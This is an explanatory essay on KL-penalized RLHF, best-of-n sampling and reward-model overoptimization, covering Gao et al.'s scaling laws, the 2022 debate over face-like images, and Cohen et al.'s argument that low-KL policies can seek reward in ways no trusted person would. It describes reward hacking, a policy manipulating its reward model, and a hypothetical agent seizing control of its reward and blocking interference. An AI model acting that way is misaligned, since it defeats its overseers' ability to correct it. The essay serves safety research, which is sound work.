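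The error comes from drawing the same response repeatedly, so the formula is nearly right for long texts, where repeats are rare. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found it loose even at around 20 draws from a 9-billion-parameter model. The correction favours best-of-n, because earlier comparisons overstated its divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other measures of divergence.

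Best-of-$n$ can never make a response more than $n$ times as probable as it was under the prior, a safeguard that the KL penalty lacks. If gibberish has a prior probability of $10^{-12}$, the best of 1,000 draws is gibberish at most once in a billion attempts, no matter how high its reward is.

In the original worked example, where gibberish has a prior of 1 in 10,000, the best of 1,000 draws is gibberish 9.5 per cent of the time and good text otherwise. The divergence is 2.65 nats. The KL-penalized optimum has the same divergence when $\beta$ is about 1.12, but a third of its output is gibberish. Its reward is higher than that of best-of-1,000, about 3.9 points against 2.8, but only because the reward model overrates gibberish.

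The difference arises because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the condition under which the two methods produce the same distribution, which amounts to the reward being a multiple of $\ln u$ plus a constant. Here $u$ is a response's rank on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so best-of-n behaves like a KL-penalized policy with reward $\ln u$ and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. Like a classifier's log probability, this reward cannot exceed zero. Because it depends only on rank, gibberish that scores 1,000 gets the same reward as gibberish that scores 10 if both rank highest.

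A softer version uses the scores themselves. It draws $n$ responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, prove that for bounded rewards its output approaches $\pi^*$ as $n$ grows. The tuned model's ideal distribution is thus what an unlimited search through the reference model's samples would produce. A finite search can give very different results. If high-scoring gibberish has a prior of $10^{-12}$, a search with a thousand draws will almost certainly miss it, even when $\beta$ is so small that gibberish dominates $\pi^*$.

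### Where the match ends

*CoDe* (2025) is a method for steering diffusion models under the KL-penalized objective. It keeps the generator frozen, as in the 2016 image experiment, whereas reinforcement learning optimizes the same objective by changing the weights. In theory, both have the same optimum, $\pi^*$, because it depends only on the reference model, the reward and $\beta$.

Responses share the model's weights, so an update that makes one more probable can also raise the probability of others that no reward model has scored. Many small updates can also add up to a change that sampling from the reference model would, in practice, never produce. Stiennon and colleagues' overoptimized summaries came from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the reference model. Sampling from the frozen reference model until an event of probability $e^{-250}$ occurred would take more than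 $10^{108}$ attempts on average.

The KL penalty is also soft, and it applies to the average over the policy's responses instead of to each one. For example, a string could consist of 24 tokens that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance under the reference model. A policy that returned this string once in 100 responses, and otherwise wrote as the reference model does, would have a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats. A developer who watched only the average would see nothing alarming, even though the reference model would practically never produce the string. The penalty still makes such behaviour hard to learn. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the reward model would have to overrate the string by about 8 points before the best policy used it that often.

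The formula describes the end point of training, and a real run may stop well short of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that nobody computes $\pi^*$ for a large language model, because that would mean listing every response. Developers use approximate methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses the result of Korbak and colleagues, accordingly says that training approaches Bayesian inference "as it converges". It adds that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain the regular curves measured for reward against KL divergence.

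Incomplete optimization can produce a better policy than the optimum. In the worked example at $\beta = 1$, suppose that training never samples any gibberish and finds the best policy among the readable texts. That policy writes 55 per cent ordinary text and 45 per cent good text. By the identity from the derivation, its objective is 0.85 points below the optimum, but only a policy that writes gibberish more than half the time could close that gap. Failing to reach the optimum therefore protects against a bad target. This protection ends once training samples the gibberish, which is more likely with a longer run or a better optimizer.

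## October 2022: the dispute over the most face-like face

In October 2022, people who disagreed about AI risk argued over whether a generative prior offers real protection against a flawed scorer. The argument, in online comments on Grace's list of counterarguments, started with pictures of faces and moved on to essays, at which point one commenter compared guided image generation with KL-penalized tuning of a language model.

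### Learning what a face is

Grace was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had argued that human value is fragile. If an AI system's goals left out a single thing, such as boredom, the future it preferred might repeat one otherwise perfect moment again and again. Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. But generators rarely make that kind of mistake. She showed eight unselected pictures from a website of generated faces, and recalled one failure, a face of neon green goo. If AI learned her values as well as it learns faces, she thought it might act on them better than she does. She made an exception for a system that only pretends to have the values its developers wanted, because its real goals could be almost anything.

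Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about AI risk, replied on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that he accepted AI can work out what a face is, but objected that if you ask it for the most face-like thing possible, the result doesn't look much like a human face.

Grace's evidence is about a generator. The website used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. Soares was talking about a scorer and a very strong search. Grace and Soares can both be right, and the fooling images of 2014 and the generator experiment of 2016 suggest that they are.

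### The centre of the code space

One commenter thought Soares's request was confused. The commenter argued that a machine learning researcher would take the most face-like face to be the one at the point of highest density in the generator's code space. The codes come from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, so setting every number in the code to zero gives this point. The commenter posted the result for StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN that generates faces, and described such results as perfectly normal human faces.

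The most probable code need not give the most probable picture, however. Another commenter suggested measuring density over pixels instead, which is easy if the generator $G$ is invertible, meaning that each picture comes from exactly one code. For a picture $x = G(z)$,

$$\ln p(x) = \ln p(z) - \ln \left| \det J_G(z) \right|$$

The last term measures how much the generator stretches the space around the code $z$. A picture therefore has a high density if its code is probable, or if the generator squeezes many nearby codes into nearly the same picture. For example, if the code is a single number and the generator is $G(z) = e^z$, the most probable code, 0, gives an output of 1, but the density of the output is highest at about 0.37.

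The commenter wondered what an invertible generator would show. Glow is one, and it assigns a high density to a plain grey square. Karczewski and colleagues later found that blurring a photograph of a face also raises its likelihood under a diffusion model. The most probable picture of a face is therefore probably much too smooth. In the same discussion, a commenter similarly remarked that the most probable essay would be a single word, or the same word repeated if one corrects for length.

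The ordinary face is still good evidence about the generator. StyleGAN2's codes have 512 numbers, so a random code is almost always about 22 or 23 units from the centre. The generator had practically never been trained on a code near zero, but it produced a normal face from one anyway. However, no scorer was involved, so the picture can't be used to answer Soares.

### Sampling good essays

A critic of Grace's analogy illustrated this problem using the example of an essay. Someone who wants a really good essay is looking for the one that scores highest on their measure of quality, not the most probable one. A generator only has to approximate the distribution of faces, but a scorer has to stay reliable under a search for its mistakes, which the critic considered far harder than being reliable on its training distribution.

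A defender of the analogy answered that modern image generators combine a model of realistic images with a model that steers towards the prompt, rather than maximizing a scorer as DeepDream roughly did. The defender argued that, similarly, the only way to get a good essay is to sample from the distribution of good essays.

The critic then compared classifier guidance to doing RLHF on essays for quality with a KL penalty. Guidance does push towards "faciness", but with a limit on how far the picture can move from the prior. The critic agreed that this limit helps keep images realistic, that removing it produces nightmarish pictures, and that the same applies to essays.

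By this point the two were describing much the same thing. The distribution of good essays is the best KL-penalized policy when the reward is $\ln p(\text{good} \mid y)$ and $\beta = 1$, as in the earlier example of inoffensive texts. A smaller $\beta$ only pushes the policy further in the same direction, so the choice between sampling and maximizing is partly a choice of how strongly to favor good essays.

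Sampling still requires a good scorer, though, especially when the goal is rare. Suppose a scorer passes every good essay and also one bad essay in 1,000. If 5 per cent of essays are good, fewer than 2 per cent of the essays that pass are bad. If only one essay in a million is good enough, 99.9 per cent of the essays that pass are mistakes at the same error rate. These mistakes occur even though nobody has searched for the scorer's weaknesses. The defender partly accepted that the scorer might be the hard part, but insisted that the ability to write typical essays matters too.

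### More pressure from the scorer

In a later discussion of Grace's post, a commenter who also favoured diffusion models distinguished three things a developer can increase. A stronger generator produces more realistic pictures, and a stronger scorer recognizes the target better. Of the three, only giving the scorer more weight produces bizarre pictures. The commenter compared doing so to building a great AI and then intentionally crippling it.

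For language models, that comparison is too generous. The weight on the scorer corresponds to $1/\beta$, and developers have an ordinary reason to raise it because they want more reward. The commenter also asked why anyone would keep a discriminator fixed while the generator learned to fool it, instead of retraining the two together. RLHF usually keeps the reward model fixed while the policy trains against it, although developers can collect new preference comparisons between runs.

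Guided image generation had also already had trouble with a separate scorer. *GLIDE* (2021) compared two ways of steering a text-to-image diffusion model. One used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, and the other was classifier-free guidance, which needs no separate scorer. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more, and the researchers suspected that it was finding adversarial examples. They asked people to compare pictures made at each method's best guidance strength, and converted the answers into chess-style Elo ratings.

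| Method | Match to caption | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |

People preferred classifier-free guidance on both counts, so CLIP guidance's higher CLIP score was misleading. This supports the critic's worry about scorers, because the score was already unreliable at a guidance strength that people liked. It also supports the defender, because the better method samples from what the generator has learned about pictures with a given caption. Using an exploitable scorer was still better than using none, since CLIP guidance beat no guidance on both counts, by a wide margin for the caption.

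The commenter in the later discussion thought distorted faces were the wrong thing to worry about. If an AI system planned by generating possible futures and scoring them, too much weight on the scorer would produce an unrealistic plan, which would fail. The dangerous case would be a strong generator with a weak scorer, where, for example, a request for a happy child returns a very realistic picture of a corpse. Ziegler and colleagues accidentally trained a language model with a reversed reward, and it failed in much this way. Its text was fluent, but its content was as bad as the labelers' ratings could make it.

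A better scorer needs judges who can tell good results from bad ones. Ronny Fernandez, who had asked Soares for his opinion, pointed out that people are perfect at recognizing faces but not good worlds. Some plans could look wonderful to them, and to a model trained on their judgments, and still be awful. The critic made a similar argument about Potemkin villages, that if a task is very difficult, fooling the judges has to be at least as difficult, or the system may fool them instead of doing the task. This risk is greater for essays than for faces, because a reader can miss a false claim in a well-written essay much more easily than a missing nose in a picture of a face.

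### Quality for typicality

The critic mainly objected that the KL penalty works by trading quality for typicality. This does little harm with faces, which are common in ordinary collections of pictures, but more when the goal is unlike anything in the prior. The critic believed that most good futures would seem very strange to people today. A penalty on plans would rule out anything too different from what people have done before.

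Under the formula for the best policy, if the reference model writes a certain kind of essay once in a billion attempts, that kind must score 20.7 points higher than ordinary essays to become equally common at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$ it needs only 2.1 points. Unusual essays can therefore become common despite the penalty if the scorer gives them enough extra credit.

The penalty also depends only on probability, so a brilliant kind of essay and a worthless kind are penalized equally if the reference model is equally unlikely to write them. Lowering $\beta$ reduces the penalty on both, leaving only their scores to distinguish them. This is the strongest version of the objection, because the prior helps least when the developer wants something new.

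The objection is weaker when the novelty comes from combining familiar parts, because the KL penalty depends on how probable that kind of essay is as a whole. *GLIDE* reports a model that could draw a corgi in a bow tie and a birthday hat. The model had more trouble with prompts that contradict what pictures normally show, such as a cat with eight legs or a car with triangular wheels.

The defender replied that a planning system would have to train on its own simulated plans, and would eventually learn to do new things that way. People, after all, have little difficulty imagining strange futures. Retraining does move the prior towards the goal, but it also means that the prior no longer holds the system near human examples. (Whether tuning actually finds outputs that the reference model almost never produces became a question for experiments with little or no KL penalty in 2025 and 2026.)

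A typical action isn't always safe. In the later discussion, another commenter considered a system that stays close to what people would do. Building a powerful AI that maximizes some goal would probably count as fairly typical, because a person might try it.

### A generator that has never seen a face

The critic predicted that it would be very fiddly or impossible to get good faces that aren't "weird and nightmarish" by training a diffusion model on all images except those containing faces, then using a classifier to steer it towards faces.

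OpenAI had run nearly the same experiment ten months earlier, for a different reason. To make misuse harder, it removed pictures of people from the training data of a smaller model, with 300 million parameters, that it planned to release. *GLIDE* reports that the researchers then tried adversarial prompts and never got a recognizable human.

Next they put this model into a public program that uses CLIP to steer image generation. That version of CLIP was trained on unfiltered data, so it had learned what people look like. The combination produced some recognizable facial expressions. However, the same CLIP model produced pictures of roughly the same quality when it steered a public diffusion model trained on ImageNet.

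So a scorer can get something face-like from a generator that has seen almost no people, which counts against the idea that a withheld class is impossible to reach. But a recognizable expression falls well short of a good face, and the result is compatible with the critic's prediction that the process would be difficult and the faces strange. The filter targeted people, so animal faces presumably remained in the data, and the generator may have learned eyes and mouths from them.

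The comparison with ImageNet doesn't isolate the effect of the missing pictures. Many ImageNet photographs include people, even though few of its categories are about them, and the two generators differed in other ways. The human ratings showed that steering with CLIP has weaknesses, so CLIP could be partly responsible for poor faces. The Plug and Play system's failure to draw "people" in 2016 was similarly ambiguous because its captioning network was easy to fool.

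A cleaner test would use the same scorer to steer two generators that differ only in whether their training data included faces. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company checked its data filters by training two models with the same settings, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. Testing the critic's prediction would require a pair like this in which the filter removed faces, and a scorer that recognizes faces to steer both models towards them.

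## 2022 to 2023: measuring how far a reward model can be pushed

Both sides of the October 2022 dispute agreed that optimizing too hard against a scorer makes the output worse, but they had no measurement of how hard is too hard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this the same month in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using reward models that ranged in size by a factor of a thousand. Experiments on this scale were feasible because they didn't use human labelers.

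### A gold reward model in place of people

Human comparisons are expensive, and fitting a formula takes a great many of them, especially when two policies differ only slightly. Gao and colleagues therefore chose one large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier work on training GPT-3 to follow instructions. The experiment then ran as follows:

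1. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, which had first imitated human demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model scored both responses in each pair, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers kept for testing.
3. Smaller reward models, the proxies, learned to predict these preferences. They had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
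4. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO searched for responses that one proxy scored highly.
5. The gold model scored the results but had no influence on the search.

The researchers shifted all scores so that the untuned policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. They used no KL penalty except in one set of runs.

### Two formulas

Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$. The square root is a natural choice because, if scores under the reference model follow a bell curve, the average score can rise at most in proportion to $d$. Moving a bell curve by $m$ standard deviations without changing its shape produces a KL divergence of $m^2/2$ nats, so a shift of one standard deviation produces half a nat and a shift of four produces 8 nats.

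The gold scores rose more slowly than that and then fell. For best-of-n, the fitted formula is

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the untuned policy. (The $\beta$s here are unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.) Dividing each formula by $d$ gives the average gain per unit of distance. For best-of-n, this average starts at $\alpha_{\text{bon}}$ and drops by $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ with every further unit. For reinforcement learning, it is $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ at a distance of 1 and drops by $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ each time the distance grows by a factor of about 2.72. So $\alpha$ measures the average gain early in the search, and $\beta$ measures how quickly it falls. The reinforcement learning formula has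 an infinite slope at $d = 0$, and Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold there.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve:

$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \quad R^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\text{bon}}}; \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}, \quad R^*_{\text{RL}} = \beta_{\text{RL}}\, d^*_{\text{RL}}$$

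(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Take invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
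| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
| 150 | 12.2 | out of reach | 1.21 |
| 403 | 20.1 | out of reach | 0.00 |

Best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 draws here, and reaching 16 nats would take 24 million draws. The reinforcement-learning policy peaks much later and declines slowly, but at 403 nats it is no better than the untuned model. The proxy's score would normally have kept rising throughout, since it grew roughly linearly with $d$ in the experiments.

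Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They then extended the search to 60,000 draws, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new scores well. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker because, although coefficients fitted to the early part of a run could be extrapolated to the later part, they had already seen such data when they chose the formula. They did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

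### Noise and unfamiliar text

A proxy can disappoint simply because it is noisy. Suppose its score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. The expected gold score of a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x} \, \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

where $X$ is the gold score and $Z$ is the noise. If the two vary equally, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. But half of a growing number still grows, so this kind of error can never make the gold score fall.

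Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses that are off-distribution for the proxy. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. On this reading, noise reduces $\alpha$ and off-distribution errors produce $\beta$. The experiment doesn't test this interpretation directly. A commenter on leogao's post about the paper, *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, doubted that the effects separate so neatly. In reply, leogao defended the division for simple noise and agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry".

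### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave better gold scores. With the policy and the amount of data held constant, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, for both search methods. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, so only $\beta$ reflected the benefit of a larger proxy. The peak gold score is sensitive to $\beta$. In the invented example, cutting $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ from 0.2 to 0.18 raises the peak by a quarter, to 1.86, and moves it from 55 nats to 106.

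More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Guessing gives a prediction loss of 0.693, and one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686. Repeating the same data didn't help. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on test data withstand the same amount of search, however they reached that loss.

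Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) and test it with much newer models. Their gold model is a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, searched up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy could reach.

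This peak rose in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation and plain $\ln M$ for 99.0 per cent. The difference was statistically clear only for the two larger proxies. Under either formula, returns diminish fast. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40 per cent.

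Their theory also explains where the square root of KL comes from. If gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy with KL budget $K$ can gain at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of compared responses that are relevant to a given prompt. $M$ comparisons say something about at most $2M$ responses, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve is only about $\sqrt{2 \ln 2M}$ standard deviations above average. A larger KL budget can't make up for missing information. With 100,000 comparisons, all of them relevant, any budget beyond about 12 nats is wasted. Aouad and colleagues trained no policy, however. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the ideal KL-penalized policy, and they name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

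The size of the policy mattered less than the size of the reward model. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from the search. Gold scores for both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not find the proxy's flaws sooner. The researchers suggest, citing Korbak and colleagues, that a larger policy may just be a better prior. The result is preliminary because they tested only two sizes.

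The 6-billion-parameter policy drifted less than the smaller one in the same number of training steps, but at any given KL divergence it exploited the proxy about as much. Later summaries don't always match these results. Lambert lists bigger policy models among the remedies for overoptimization, on the grounds that they can raise reward at smaller KL divergences.

### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

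Best-of-n improved the gold score, and also damaged it, at far lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning did. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which ran a version of the experiment with open models, gives an idea of the difference. Best-of-12,500 corresponds to 8.4 nats by the usual formula (strictly an upper bound), while the paper's plots of PPO runs extend to 150 nats.

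Best-of-n only selects from the reference model's samples, and doubling the number of samples adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence. With PPO, each change to the policy builds on the last. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, $d$, grew at a roughly steady rate.

Many of the changes made during training can leave the reward unchanged. Suppose that the reference model begins its answers in 1,000 equally likely and equally good ways, and that training settles on one of them. This adds $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats, of KL divergence with no change in reward. With the same 6.9 nats, best-of-n could pick the best of about 2,700 responses. Conversely, a small change aimed at the right behaviour can affect the reward a great deal. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a good measure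 of search within one method but shouldn't be used to compare methods. Their caution applies to Lambert's description of it in *Lecture 10* as the "optimization distance spent".

Plotting the gold score against the proxy score instead makes the two methods look more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needs a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it eventually peaks at a higher gold score.

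KL divergence is also a poor guide to where a reward model can be trusted. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares the KL penalty with a method that estimates which responses the reward model's training data covers. The second method avoided overoptimization at KL divergences where runs with a KL penalty had already failed. (Theoretical work in 2024 took up the question of why a moderate KL divergence still permits bad policies.)

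### The KL penalty and early stopping

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty and varied its weight, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Penalized and unpenalized runs had the same gold score at the same KL divergence. A heavier penalty only made a run settle at a lower KL divergence. Stopping an unpenalized run at that divergence, which is called early stopping, would have given the same gold score.

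The penalty did raise the proxy score at any given KL divergence. This fits the formula for the best KL-penalized policy, since no other policy with the same KL divergence can have a higher average proxy score. The formula doesn't involve the gold score. In these runs, the penalty didn't raise the gold score at the same KL divergence, so it widened the gap between the two scores.

This result is less secure than the others. In the post about the paper, leogao reports that it appeared in some other settings but not in others. He guesses that penalized runs need many more steps to reach the same KL divergence, and that the extra steps "do something weird". A commenter pointed out that the penalized and early-stopped policies must differ because their proxy scores differ, and that their gold scores just happened to match. The commenter also expected the equivalence to fail for a very good proxy,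 because a higher proxy score would then mean a higher gold score. PPO's own limit on the size of each update also complicates the comparison. Gao and colleagues say that this limit seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and that they don't know why.

In one setting, Gao and colleagues observed that the penalty had no measurable effect on the gold score at a given KL divergence. Other researchers have cited this result in incompatible ways. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) fairly cites it for the claim that a penalty may not improve performance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the claim that a penalty degrades performance. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization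 at a given KL divergence, which is the opposite of what the gap between the scores showed.

Staying near the reference model still helps, because a policy that stops at 50 nats avoids the damage at 400, whether a penalty or a person stopped it. But it is hard to know where to stop outside the laboratory, without a gold score to watch. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, a KL penalty prevented overoptimization on its own only at a weight of 0.2, with a large loss of gold score, presumably because it held the policy short of the peak. When they trained five proxy reward models and gave each response the lowest of the five scores, a weight of 0.01 was enough. Miao and colleagues propose a warning signal instead, which is the share of responses that look like outliers in the reward model's internal representation.

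Developers can also replace the reward model partway through the search. If the search covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model, and the coefficients stay the same, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \ln k$. In the invented example, three stages would raise the score at the old peak from 1.48 to 3.10. Gao and colleagues warn that such gains can't continue forever. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which also used a gold model, found that overoptimization shrank with each round but improvements began to level off after three.

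### What a gold model can miss

The paper prints answers to only one question, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answers come from best-of-n with the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a small proxy.

| Draws | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
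| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

As the search widened, the right answer, the sponge, stopped being the proxy's top-scoring answer. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge. This is only one riddle, and Gao and colleagues note that individual questions don't follow the clean average trend. Still, it shows that a rising gold score doesn't always mean a better answer.

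The answers are all more or less readable English, as expected when they are chosen from the reference model's own samples. The paper includes no samples from the reinforcement-learning policies, which drifted much further, and leogao says the team did little qualitative analysis. We therefore can't tell from the falling gold curve whether those policies wrote gibberish, repeated themselves or produced fluent exploits. According to a footnote, policies in related experiments wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better, and Miao and colleagues describe redundancy and excessive caution late in training. These are mostly failures of content and style in readable text.

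The gold model might not have given gibberish low scores anyway, because like other reward models trained on human comparisons, it had little basis for scoring degenerate text. The proxies share its GPT-3 architecture and were trained on its labels, so they may also share its mistakes. If both overrate the same nonsense, the experiment records an improvement. People reading the output might well have judged that quality peaked earlier than the gold score did. The larger gold model that Aouad and colleagues used in 2026 may make fewer such mistakes, but it has the same limitation in principle.

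The design also leaves out the difference between what annotators choose and what people want. According to leogao, that mismatch plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective. Gao and colleagues add that their formulas may fail for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model, which they did not think 2022 models could do.

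## 2024: policies with low KL that no person would follow

Developers use a KL penalty to keep a policy near the reference model, but they mostly care about how far it has moved from the behaviour of people they trust. The reference model imitates people imperfectly. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a policy can exploit the flaws in this imitation while its KL divergence from the reference model stays small. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that rare but enormous errors in the reward can make the KL penalty almost useless.

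### Close to the imitation, far from the people

Pretraining keeps the divergence KL(people ‖ model) small. This divergence increases a lot when the model gives too little probability to something people do, but barely increases when the model gives a small probability to something people never do. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then keeps KL(policy ‖ model) small. Developers also want KL(policy ‖ people) to be small, but the other two being small doesn't guarantee this, because KL divergence violates the triangle inequality.

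Cohen and colleagues prove this with an example about a single yes-or-no choice. Suppose that a trusted person never presses a certain button, that the imitator presses it 0.5 per cent of the time, and that the policy copies the imitator exactly. Then

$$\begin{aligned} D_{\text{KL}}(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{imitator}) &= \ln \frac{1}{0.995} \approx 0.005 \\ D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{imitator}) &= 0 \\ D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{person}) &= \infty \end{aligned}$$

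The problem is smaller than the infinity suggests, because the policy presses the button only once in 200 attempts. But training can raise that share if pressing the button earns a high reward. A policy that always presses it has a KL divergence of only $\ln 200$, or about 5.3 nats, from the imitator.

### Simple behaviour in unfamiliar situations

Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 suggests that even an ideal imitator would leave some of these gaps open. The theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that no real computer could run. This ideal imitator gives an initial weight to every computer program that might describe how the trusted people behave, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes what the people do.

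The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that has predicted the people well so far.
2. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and from then on does whatever earns a high reward.
3. The variant needs extra code to describe the event, the reward, a search for high-reward actions, and how high a reward to aim for. Call the extra length $\Delta$ bits.
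4. Until the event happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of past data can favour the original. The variant keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight.
5. Every program has such a variant. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its probability to reward-seeking behaviour.

A policy can imitate people until the event and seek reward afterwards. Its KL divergence from the imitator is then at most

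$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{imitator}) \le \Delta \ln 2$$

(The paper's theorem statement divides by $\ln 2$ instead, which gives a looser limit than its proof.) If the extra code took 100 bits, an invented figure, the limit would be 69 nats over the rest of the agent's existence, even if the trusted people would never behave that way.

More data barely helps. As the data grows, more simple events have already happened, so the next new one takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the description lengthens extremely slowly. There are always simple events that haven't happened yet. For example, a record of actions reaches its ten-billionth step only once, and "step ten billion" is a short description.

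The conclusion that this is dangerous also assumes that a policy with nearly the highest possible reward would be bad for people. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that takes control of its own reward and prevents anyone from interfering. The theorem relies on an imitator that contains every possible program, including complete planners, and a real language model may contain no such planner for a policy to use. The researchers acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but they regard it as a model of very careful and open-minded reasoning, and think that a failure there should make people wary of increasingly good imitators.

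They don't blame KL divergence in particular. If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, any policy with finite KL divergence from it must too. Total variation distance, another common measure of the difference between two distributions, lacks this property. Under a limit on total variation, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize the reward, even when the reference policy is the trusted person.

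### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the pretrained version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, by having it continue a transcript between a teacher and a student. The policy in training wrote the teacher's lines, and the original Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment classifier scored each completed student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the policy received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

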